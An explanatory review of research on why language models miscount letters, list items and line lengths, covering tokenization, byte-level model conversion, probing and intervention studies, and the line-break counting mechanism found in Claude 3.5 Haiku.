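Accuracy at counting more than doubled, but the model still got nearly three-quarters of the counts wrong even though each token came with its spelling. Neither model reversed any of the words. They usually wrote the word forwards, giving "wheat" where the answer was "taehw". A larger model with more training would surely do better, but it might also need the spelling vectors less.

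The spelling vectors also slightly improved scores on most standard benchmarks. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose from 67.6% to 71.6%, and the overall gain in predicting text was equivalent to about 8% of the training computation. Most of this general benefit seems to come from the extra vectors themselves, whether or not they spell the right word. In a control experiment that gave each token the spelling of another, randomly chosen token, the model kept about three-quarters of the improvement in predicting text.

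### Converting a model to bytes

Models that process text as bytes receive each letter separately, at least in English. Until recently, they lagged behind ordinary models, partly because few groups could afford to train them from scratch at a competitive scale. In October 2026, researchers from LMU Munich, the Allen Institute for AI and three other universities published *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes* in *Nature*. Their method converts an already trained model to use bytes. According to LMU Munich's news release *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this takes less than one percent of the training that such a model typically needs.

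Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, an earlier preprint from the same team, describe how they converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute. The converted model, Bolmo, processes text as follows:

1. Every byte gets a vector. The model adds the old embedding of the longest token that ends at that byte, so after the y of "strawberry" it might add the embedding for "berry".
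2. A small new layer lets each byte's vector take in information from the bytes before it.
3. Another new component groups the bytes into patches, cutting the text almost exactly where the old tokenizer did. It can look one byte ahead, which lets it cut after "flower" in "flowerbed" without also doing so in "flowers".
4. The vector at the last byte of each patch goes into the original Olmo 3 network, which does most of the work.
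5. Four small new layers combine the network's output with the byte vectors and predict the next byte, along with whether a patch ends there.

The large network still works on chunks about the size of tokens, which reduces computation. The smaller layers before and after it have access to the letters, and the vector for each patch can contain information about its spelling.

Minixhofer and colleagues train the model in two stages. In the first, they freeze the original network and train the new parts to imitate the ones they replace. The new parts learn to cut the text where the tokenizer did, to produce vectors that have the same effect on the network's first four layers as the old embeddings, and to give each chunk of text the same probability as before. In the second stage, they train the whole model on text equivalent to 39.3 billion tokens so that the network can learn to use the information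 about bytes.

The training text also included exercises in spelling words, reversing them, and swapping, deleting or replacing letters. These exercises made up 0.04% of the text and used none of the words in the CUTE test. Minixhofer and colleagues also gave the original Olmo 3 the same further training but kept its tokenizer, to separate the effect of this practice from the effect of using bytes.

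| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with the same further training | Bolmo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUTE (English) | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE (other languages) | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Average of the two | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Science questions (multiple choice) | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |

Bolmo beats the original model by 19 points on the letter tests. Fifteen of those points appear without any change to the tokenizer, and the switch to bytes accounts for the other four. Valentin Hofmann, the *Nature* paper's last author, told LMU Munich that converted models are substantively better at tasks such as spelling a word backwards. The scores are consistent with this claim, but much of the improvement probably comes from practice.

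Results from other byte models confirm that seeing individual letters is not enough for letter skills. Minixhofer and colleagues tested three of about the same size that were trained from scratch. These models averaged 47 to 49 on the letter tests, below the unmodified Olmo 3. Olmo 3 had probably seen far more text, so it may have had more chances to learn spelling than the byte models had to practise using the letters they saw. Minixhofer and colleagues also report that their converted models did not learn these skills in the short training period unless it included the exercises. They conclude that such skills depend mainly on scale but emerge sooner in byte models.

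The converted model, Bolmo, is somewhat slower than Olmo 3 and worse at mathematics. It generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3, and takes about 1 second instead of 0.8 to process a 72,000-byte prompt. With longer patches, it would overtake Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch, with some loss of quality. Its mathematics score fell by 6.4 points, but further training alone lowered the tokenized model's score by 5.5, so the switch to bytes explains little of the decline.

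### Errors that remain

CUTE tests whether models can spell, compare and edit words, but not whether they can count letters. Bolmo's scores therefore show that it can use letters better, but not that it can count them. The best evidence on counting still comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests with separated strings. Immediate answers became far less accurate as the strings grew, even though every letter had its own token, which fits the limit set by a fixed number of layers.

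A running count doesn't remove every error either. Zhang and colleagues tested strings of 80 to 100 letters made up of z, b, r and e, with quotation marks around each letter. The model counted z's correctly 61.6% of the time and e's 51.9%, with b and r in between. The rarer a letter is in English, the better the model counted it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention has more trouble picking out common letters because their embeddings contain more unrelated information. The letter "a", for instance, is also a word. They did not test this explanation, but the errors can't come from letters being hidden inside longer tokens, because each letter was a separate token.

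So tokenization explains part of the problem, and lack of practice with letters and the difficulty of adding up many items before answering explain much of the rest. These experiments measure only a model's answers, so they can't rule out that it sometimes computes the right total and then gives a different one.

### Counting with a program

A model that can run code doesn't need direct access to the letters in a word. To count the r's in "strawberry", it can write a line of Python such as `"strawberry".count("r")`. The software around the model converts its tokens back into ordinary text before running the code, so Python works on the actual characters. The software then adds the result to the context for the model to repeat. The model only has to copy the word correctly and choose the right operation.

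In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, models specialised in programming counted perfectly when explicitly asked for Python code. When the same models answered in their own words, they did no better than the general models they were based on, and they did not reliably use code unless told to.

A correct answer obtained by running code doesn't show whether the model's activations contain the count. Getting a correct answer also depends on whether the code matches the question. Python treats uppercase and lowercase letters as different, so `"strawberry".count("R")` returns zero, and a model that repeats the output will report that the word has no r's.

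## Correct counts inside the model, wrong counts in the answer

A model that gives the wrong count may still have the right one in its activations. Several studies in 2026 applied probes to the activations of open models and usually recovered the correct count, even when the model's answer was wrong. But a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with counting, and attempts to make models use the encoded count have had mixed results.

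### Letter counts in small models

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues gave unfinished sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and took the most probable next token as the answer. They balanced the 10,000 prompts so that 1, 2 and 3 were each correct a third of the time. The models did barely better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma defaulted to "1", while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers evenly over the three counts regardless of the word.

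To test whether the activations encoded the count anyway, Datta and colleagues fitted a linear classifier for each letter at each layer. For each letter, they collected 1,000 words without it, 1,000 that contain it once, 1,000 that contain it twice, and so on until they ran out of words. No word appeared in both the training and test sets.

In the early layers of Qwen 2.5 3B, a probe on a single token recovered how many times the letter occurs in that token with more than 90% accuracy. At the last token of the word, where the model has to combine what it has stored about all the word's tokens, probes recovered the total with more than 80% accuracy. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy stayed below 80%.

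The answer comes from that last position, so attention has to carry the count there from the word, and some of the information seems to get lost on the way. Datta and colleagues used activation patching to study this. They copied activations from a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" into a run on the same sentence about "ada", and measured how far this moved the answer back toward the one for "apple". No attention layer had a strong effect, but many had small effects, under 5%. This suggests that information may get lost because the model has no dedicated route for the count.

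A probe at the last position still does far better than the model, but the raw percentages exaggerate the gap because the probe has an easier task. It gets credit for recognising words without the letter, which the model never had to do, and simple classifiers can detect a letter's presence fairly well from embeddings. For a rare letter, the only possible counts may be zero and one, so guessing would be right half the time.

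Larger and instruction-tuned versions of the models did little better. Most of the instruction-tuned ones alternated between "1" and "2" and got about 40% right. The models also did worse on words with more tokens, which seems to contradict CharBench. But always answering "1" could produce this effect by itself, because that answer is right only when the letter occurs once, and words with many tokens tend to be long and to repeat letters.

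### Counting items in a list

Tokenization hides the letters of a word from a model, but not the items of a list. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters how many items a bracketed list contained. The lists had 3 to 15 items, separated by spaces, and came in five kinds, including common English words and random strings such as "88h8jc". Every model received the same 1,300 prompts.

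| Model | Correct, common words | Correct, random strings | Probe correct when the model is wrong | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | 89% | even number for an odd one |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | 85% | even number for an odd one |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | 86% | slightly too high |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | 93% | even number for an odd one |
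| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | 90% | even number for an odd one |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | 95% | a few mid-sized numbers |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | 96% | too low |

Qwen 32B correctly counted all twenty lists of ten common words but only one of the twenty lists of eleven, for which it usually answered "12". It got none of the lists of fifteen right.

Every model counted random strings more accurately than everyday nouns, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though random strings take up more tokens. In one example, eleven random strings take up 49 tokens and eleven nouns take up 11. This doesn't prove that extra tokens help, because random strings also differ more from one another, which may make them easier to keep apart. But it is evidence against the idea that these models miscount lists because the tokenizer breaks up the items.

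Ait Hou and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the last layer's activations at the position where the answer forms, using 520 lists of common words. When the model's answer was wrong, the probe's estimate rounded to the true count 85% to 96% of the time. With shuffled labels, it was right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common count among a model's errors would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. The probes did almost as well when the model was wrong as when it was right (85% versus 95% for Qwen 32B), so the information they picked up had little influence on whether the model answered correctly.

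Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, used an even simpler list, the word "apple" repeated ten times. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B always answered "8" and Llama 3.2 3B always answered "14", while the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen were correct. Probes on Llama 1B still recovered the length of such lists almost perfectly from the first layer onwards, explaining more than 99% of the variation (R² above 0.99). In the model's middle and later layers, the probes were more precise for repeated words, which the model miscounted, than for lists of ten different words, which it counted correctly.

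### What a successful probe shows

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so the probe could learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, and then ran a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label. ELMo cannot have learned labels invented afterwards, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task was very weak evidence about what ELMo had learned. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity.

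Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks and defend this decision at length. They argue that a probe cannot benefit from memorising labels when no test word appears in its training set, that nobody can infer a letter count from a token's number, and that a linear probe can memorise very little. They also cite *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which objects that random labels create an unnatural task best solved by pure memorising.

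Keeping the training and test words separate deals with simple memorising. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can only guess the random label of a word it hasn't seen, so a control task would have scored at chance here and added nothing. But different words can share tokens. If "blueberry" is in the training set and "raspberry" is in the test set, both may end in the token "berry", and a probe at that position could learn that "berry" usually comes with at least two r's. The single-token probes avoid this problem, because no token appears in both sets, and they had the highest accuracy. Related tokens could still help them. When Itzhak and Levy removed such tokens, their spelling score halved.

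The argument that a token's identity reveals nothing about its letters is weaker. Earlier probing studies found that grammar and English spelling patterns reveal a good deal about them, and long words tend to contain more of any common letter. A probe could therefore do well by reading a word's approximate length. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) illustrates this problem with probes that estimate the number of separate statements in a text from a numerical summary of it. The text's token count alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the right answer, higher than two of the three probes. After controlling for length, the token count's correlation vanished, while the probes kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. The probes had therefore found information about the count beyond length, which the raw scores could not have shown. Datta and colleagues do not describe a control for length.

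Even a linear probe can produce a count that the model never computed, because adding is a linear operation. If the activations contain one signal for an r near the start of a word and another for an r near the end, the probe can sum them. High accuracy would then show that the model encodes the letters in a usable form, but not that it computed the right answer before giving the wrong one. *How Much is Left?* (2026) argues that a purely linear probe cannot compute its target from weak features, which is a fair defence against many objections but doesn't rule out this kind of addition.

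For lists, the main worry is that the probe may be reading the final token's position rather than a count. Each common word in the lists is a single token, at least in the examples that Ait Hou and colleagues print, and the rest of the prompt never changes, so each extra item moves the final token exactly one place later. Models need information about position for almost everything they do, and a probe that reads it will give the right count even if the model has counted nothing. Shuffling the labels cannot reveal this, but testing the probe on lists of random strings could, because an extra item there need not add exactly one token. The paper's methods include such a transfer test for Qwen 32B, but its results section gives no figure for it.

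The same problem affects Venkatesh's probes, which he fitted to only 13 prompts, one for each length from 3 to 15. The larger Qwen models, which counted ten apples correctly, failed when he replaced the fifth apple with a banana and asked for the number of apples. Qwen 3B still answered "10", so it may have been reporting the length of the list in both tests.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows what a suitable control might look like. Its probes predict whether activations copied from a chain of thought will help a model answer directly, which depends partly on the activations' position in the chain. The control shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, so a probe that uses only position does equally well on real and shuffled labels. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels. A counting study could use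 the same control if it varied the count while keeping the position fixed.

Garcia (2026) came closer to this design in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asking how many cats a passage mentions while varying the passage's length, the spacing of the mentions and the number of other animals independently of the answer. A probe on the last token of the prompt in Qwen3 8B still gave the right count 96% of the time, which position alone can't explain. But the probe worked as early as layer 2 of 36. That is surprisingly early for a model to have finished counting through a whole passage, so the artificial passages may contain some other cue.

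The list probes aren't reading a counter that works for any length. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. Its average estimate stayed near 10, and it was never right. When they left only one length between 11 and 14 out of the training data, the probe recovered that length more than 70% of the time.

### Where the count gets lost

According to Datta and colleagues, the last layers keep the correct count out of the answer. They applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers from each of two models and tracked the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. The table shows how many percentage points each of the final components added to this gap.

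| Component | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second-to-last layer, multilayer perceptron | 4 | almost none |
| Last layer, attention | 9 | 0.2 |
| Last layer, multilayer perceptron | 8 | 7.5 |

They describe these components as a "negative circuit" that suppresses the correct answer. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed much the same pattern.

The numbers fit that description, but they could also arise if the correct count had never been in the activations. In a sample of wrong answers, the gap has to be positive at the end, because the model preferred another answer. It starts near zero because no digit has much probability in the early layers. For a model that habitually answers "1", the gap will therefore open in whichever layers the model writes the "1". Demonstrating suppression requires showing that the correct answer's own score falls. The patching experiment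 provides a little evidence of this, since one late attention head in Qwen consistently worked against the correct answer, with an effect of 10% to 15%.

Ait Hou and colleagues have better evidence that the correct answer loses an early lead, at least on their lists. Where the true count was 11, 13 or 15, they made the model begin its answer with "1" and compared the right and wrong second digits at every layer. In Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B, the right digit was ahead in the middle layers. The wrong digit overtook it only in the late layers and finished with an average probability between 77% and 92%.

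Venkatesh traces the reversal to single components, but the results are less clear. In Llama 3.2 3B, the leading number is "10" when the activations enter the layer 26 multilayer perceptron and "14" when they leave it. But "10" also leads at that point for lists of 11 and 12 words, so it may not be a count of the list. In Llama 3.2 1B, the equivalent component changes the leading number from "12" to "8". The correct answer was among the top five candidates but did not lead even before that change.

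Garcia offers a rival explanation, in which the model stores the count in a direction that the unembedding doesn't read, and nothing suppresses it. In Qwen3 8B, the logit lens puts the correct number ahead on at most 41.6% of prompts, at layer 26, and on 38.6% at the end, a drop of only three points. The cosine similarity between the count's direction and the unembedding rows for number tokens never exceeds 0.032, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), which is no higher than for a random direction. For the token the model is about to write, the figure is 0.115.

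Suppression and misalignment could both occur, in different models or on different tasks. Suppression can also help a model answer correctly. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines sentences in which a model must choose between two names, one of which has already appeared twice. In the fully trained models, certain attention heads help by lowering the score of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. A component that lowers the score of "3" may similarly be useful in most texts and harmful in a few.

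### Readable counts and used counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found clear examples of image models that count objects but don't use a count that a probe can read from their activations. In the last layer, a probe could accurately recover the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations had no effect on the answer. Replacing the activations at the same positions in the middle layers could change the answer, even though a probe could recover little from them.

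Language models show a similar mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that detects whether Gemma 2 9B is processing a true or a false statement and broke it down into many small features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. On counting, Dai and Fan (2026) report in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* that editing the readable count at the final token almost never changed the answers of six open models. These results don't settle whether a model "believes" a count that it encodes but doesn't use, which matters for tests of honesty.

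The most direct test of the suppression account is to remove the component that supposedly suppresses the correct count. If the account is right, the model should then give that count. Venkatesh tried this on Llama 3.2 3B by replacing the output of the layer 26 perceptron with either zeros or its average output on lists of different words.

| Words in the list | Answer with zeros | Answer with the average |
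| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 14 | 14 |

With the average, every answer is either right or off by one. This suggests that the model has information about the length, because it could hardly come so close without it, but six prompts are very few. The 1B model's results don't support this. Setting its layer 14 perceptron to zero left the answer for ten words at "8", changed the answer for twelve words from "8" to "16", and changed the only correct answer in the test from "8" to "7".

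Ait Hou and colleagues tested a repair on a larger scale. They multiplied the output of the perceptron in one late layer by −0.5, which halves and reverses its contribution. They chose the best layer using half of a model's errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words, then measured the result on the other half so that the choice of layer would not inflate it. The repair corrected 20% of these held-out errors in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B, although all three models tend to replace odd numbers with even ones. An early trial on eight Gemma errors had suggested a success rate of about 69%.

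Even for Qwen, the change is hard to call a repair, since in one comparison it corrected 84 answers and spoiled 182. Gradually turning the perceptron's output up or down improved accuracy on even counts from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it on odd counts from 65.3% to 58.1%. The perceptron seems to shift the model's preference between neighbouring numbers. If it were only hiding a correct count, removing its influence should improve accuracy on both even and odd counts. The change also failed to carry over to Gemma, which shows that the same visible mistake can have different internal causes.

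Garcia retrained only the nine rows of the unembedding that produce the digits 1 to 9, leaving the activations unchanged. When Qwen3 8B had to choose among those digits, its accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% at counting animals and from 49.3% to 98.0% at counting characters. When the retrained model could write freely, it scored 0% on the animals because other tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, scored higher than the digits. The retraining used labelled counting examples, so the new rows are in effect a probe. They confirm that the count can be read from the activations but don't show that the original model used it. Retraining parts of the attention layers raised accuracy in free writing from 7.2% to 83.1%, but it changes how information reaches the final position and may teach the model to count in a new way.

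### Listing the items before answering

In nearly all these experiments, the models have to give a number without a chain of thought, and a different prompt can remove the problem. When Ait Hou and colleagues told Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B to list the items before giving the total, both were correct 98% to 100% of the time, and the difference between odd and even counts disappeared. OLMo 32B reached 97% on odd counts and 100% on even ones. The models can evidently count to fifteen when each step is in the context.

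Reasoning before answering is not enough to make the counts reliable. R1-Distill writes a chain of thought first, and it still counted only 45% of the common-word lists correctly. It also showed the same bias toward even numbers as the Qwen model it derives from. Ait Hou and colleagues didn't test it with the instruction to list the items, so it is unclear whether its reasoning skipped that step or failed in some other way.

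The models in these studies are also small or old by current standards. The largest model Datta and colleagues tested has 9 billion parameters, Venkatesh's largest has 7 billion, and most of the models date from 2024. GPT-5.4 also counts letters much better after reasoning, but OpenAI doesn't release the model's activations, so outside researchers can't check whether they contain the right count when the model answers wrongly without reasoning.

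## How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length

The clearest case of a language model using a count is in predicting line breaks, where nobody asks it to count. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model trained on them has to learn where lines end. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They work at Anthropic, so they could examine and edit the model's activations.

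The main example is a sentence wrapped at 50 characters. Its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line first. In a second prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which would bring the line to only 46 characters, so the model should write it on the same line.

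Neither prompt states the line width, so the model has to infer it to get both right. The first line is 49 characters long, so the limit is at least 49. The word "the" didn't fit after it, so the limit is at most 52. Gurnee and colleagues studied only how the model makes approximate use of the earlier lines' lengths, and did not establish how closely it follows this logic. The model also has to count the characters on the current line, work out how many more will fit, and compare that with the length of a word it has not yet written.

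For broader tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### From token lengths to a line break

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. One early probe, for example, targeted a mixture of position and line width, which the model stores separately. They got further with a method that breaks activations into millions of patterns, called features, that each respond to something specific. Some features responded to the position in the line, others to the width of the previous line or the number of characters remaining. They used these features to reconstruct four steps in the model's process.

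A token's embedding contains information about the token's length in characters. Attention heads in the first layer add up these lengths to estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. One head attends to the line break for roughly the first four tokens of the line, then spreads its attention over the most recent four to eight. Its output is roughly the number of tokens times about four characters, adjusted for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads do the same over different stretches of the line. The five most important heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

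This requires only the length of each token, which is much less than the model would need to count the r's in "strawberry".

**Storing the count on a curve.** The model represents the count along a twisting curve in the residual stream. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. In the first three dimensions, the curve looks like a helix. Ten features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the counts get larger. The curve is a compromise between two simpler schemes. Placing 150 counts along a single direction, with larger counts further out, would either crowd them together or require some very large numbers, and giving each count its own dimension would take up far too much space.

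At each line break, the model stores the width of the line that has just ended, on a curve similar to the one for the current line's character count. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two by rotating one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. When the current line is almost full, its count lines up with the stored width and the head attends strongly to the earlier line break. The rotation raises the cosine similarity between the directions for a count and its matching width from at most about 0.25 to close to 1.

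A single boundary head gives an ambiguous signal. One such head produces similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain in the line. The model combines several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values in the relevant range.

To decide whether the next word fits on the line, the model compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the likely next word. Late in the model, the activations represent these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary distinguished the places where a line break came next from the others with a score of 0.91, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some of the remaining error arises because the model can't always predict the next word. In the "aluminum"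 prompt, the most influential feature raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum".

### Evidence that the model uses the count

After the model's early layers, a linear probe recovers the character count with an R² of 0.985. A second set of probes, which classify the count as one of 150 possible values, has a typical error of 5 characters. These results are consistent because, with counts spread from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 still leaves errors of about that size. An error of 5 would often be too large for this task, since "aluminum" exceeds the limit by only one character. The estimate becomes more precise over the first few layers, as later heads build on the results of earlier ones.

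A probe could estimate the number of characters in a line fairly well by reading the number of tokens since the last line break and multiplying by four, so the interventions are better evidence than the probes. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of the activations that holds the character count, the model's predictions got much worse where a line break came next and barely changed elsewhere. They deleted random directions as a comparison.

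The researchers also edited the model's character count directly. In three early layers, at the last two tokens of the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different number, leaving the text unchanged. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar edit to the two-dimensional representation of the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

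The precise edits were made on a single prompt, but they changed what the model did, which shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its character count. Dai and Fan's edits to readable counts almost never had such an effect. *How Much is Left?* reports that linear probes can estimate how much text a model has yet to write, but it doesn't call this a plan because the results don't show that the model uses the estimate.

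### Character sequences that disrupt the count

If the account of the attention heads is right, text that draws their attention away from the line break should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such text by checking what else these heads attend to, and found the string "@@". It appears in git diffs, which list changes to computer code. Code in a diff can begin partway along a line, after the second "@@", so it makes sense to start counting there.

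The researchers then put "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, where it has no such meaning, while keeping the line the same length. The heads now attended to the "@@" as well as to the previous line break. In the original prompt, the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79, but with the "@@" added it no longer reliably predicted one.

To check whether any odd insertion would do this, Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most somewhat reduced the probability of the line break but left it as the top prediction. A few, including ">>", "}}" and "||", had a large effect, and nearly all of these are common in code or as separators. Sequences that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

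Gurnee and colleagues compare these sequences to visual illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. A model misled by "@@" probably encodes the wrong length, so even a faithful report of that length would be false.

### Reproductions in open models

Other researchers have found similar curves in models whose weights are public. The broadest study is *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from the technology company T-Tech. Its researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, then measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place and how well a linear probe recovered the character count at the layer where it worked best. The paper reports line-break accuracy for most of the models they probed, but for two it gives only a range for the model's family.

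| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not given | 0.791 | 5 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (family) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (family) | 0.363 | 6 |

Size alone doesn't explain which models can do the task. The largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% of the line breaks right, while the much smaller Pythia 410M got 63.8%. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to how much wrapped text each model saw in training.

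A count that a linear probe can read doesn't guarantee good line-break predictions either. The probe did slightly better on Pythia 160M than on Pythia 410M, but the smaller model predicted far fewer breaks. Gemma 3 4B shows the opposite pattern. Its family is good at predicting line breaks, but its count is hard to read with a linear probe and may be stored in a form that doesn't suit one.

T-Tech's results differ from Anthropic's in two ways. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count is already easy to read after the first couple of layers, while none of the open models had its best layer there. The curve also seems simpler in the open models. In all of them except GPT-2, three dimensions capture 94% to 98% of the variation, while Anthropic needed six to reach 95% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This may be partly because T-Tech used one line width and Anthropic used many.

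T-Tech's evidence is correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added interventions in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. With the interpretability company Goodfire, they studied Llama 3.1 8B on text wrapped at up to 300 characters. They also found a helix, and their probe did best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. Deleting the three dimensions that contain most of the curve raised the average line-break error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting three random dimensions had no effect.

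Despite this geometry, the model's first predicted line break was off by 13.5 characters on average across all widths, largely because it sometimes broke the line 40 to 100 characters too early. When it had only one to three earlier lines from which to infer the width, the average error was 32.9 characters.

Two of Todd and colleagues' results complicate the claim that the model reads its count off a helix. First, they described the curve a second way, using the directions their probes used, and found that deleting those directions made little difference at widths up to 150. The directions that work best for a probe are therefore not quite the ones the model relies on. Second, they trained the model to make its internal helix more regular, without training it on line breaks, and the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original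 model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training must have changed something else that affects the error.

The helix may partly reflect the lengths researchers chose to test. In both T-Tech's and Todd and colleagues' analyses of Llama, it makes one full turn in about 155 characters, almost exactly the line width they used to find it. It also fits poorly when the counts extend to 300. There seems to be stronger support for the general finding that models represent a character count on a curve and use it to break lines than for any particular shape. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small model on line breaks alone and found that such a curve emerged just as the model began to break lines accurately.

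### Using a count and stating it

To decide where to break a line, the model compares the count with the line width, then outputs either a word or a line break. It can do this without producing the number 42. To state the count, it would have to convert a position on the curve into the tokens for a number, which the line-breaking task doesn't train it to do.

Deciding whether the next word fits on a line can also require less precision than stating a character count. An error of three characters makes a stated count wrong, but the decision is still right when the next word is far too long or easily fits.

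Models can also convert in the other direction, from a written number to an internal length. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B for sentences with a specified word count and last word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For requests of up to ten words, the sentences were almost always the right length. Three of the model's attention heads compare the requested length with the current position, much as boundary heads do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

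The same heads also work when no one states a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and then the start of a third. The model predicted that the third would end after about as many characters as the others. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from shorter strings, the model predicted a shorter third string too. The representations of lengths the model inferred and lengths it read as numbers were similar, with an r² of 0.93 to 0.97 after adjusting for the different units. This shared format might make it easier for a model to state a length it has inferred, but the researchers did not test that.

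Gurnee and colleagues came closest to asking for a report when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku two pieces of text and asked which was shorter. Here "@@" could change the model's answer. If the text after the "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model judged the alternative shorter, as though it had measured only from the "@@" onwards. This suggests that an explicit judgement about length can depend on the same kind of counting the model uses to decide where to break a line. But the model only had to choose between two texts, which it could do without being able to give the length of either as a number.

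No published study appears to have asked a model with this mechanism to report the count it uses. *RepProbe* (2026) makes part of the comparison for video. It asks models how many times an action is repeated in a clip, up to 20, and trains a linear probe on the same final activations that produce the answer. The probe is much more accurate than the models' answers. The video test lacks a separate behaviour that depends on the count, which line breaking provides.

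A test could combine the two in three steps:

1. Give a model wrapped text that stops partway through a line, and record whether it breaks the line before the next word.
2. Ask how many characters the unfinished line has, without allowing a chain of thought. Compare the answer with the true length and with a probe's estimate.
3. Edit the count at the end of the line, for example from 42 to 30, without changing the text. Then repeat both measurements.

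If the edit moved the line break and also brought the stated number close to 30, the model's report would depend on the count it uses. If only the line break changed, the number would have to come from somewhere else, such as a fresh estimate or a common line width like 80. A model that broke lines correctly but misstated their length would be a stronger example of encoding a count without expressing it than those in the letter-counting studies. The edit would show that the model was using the count.

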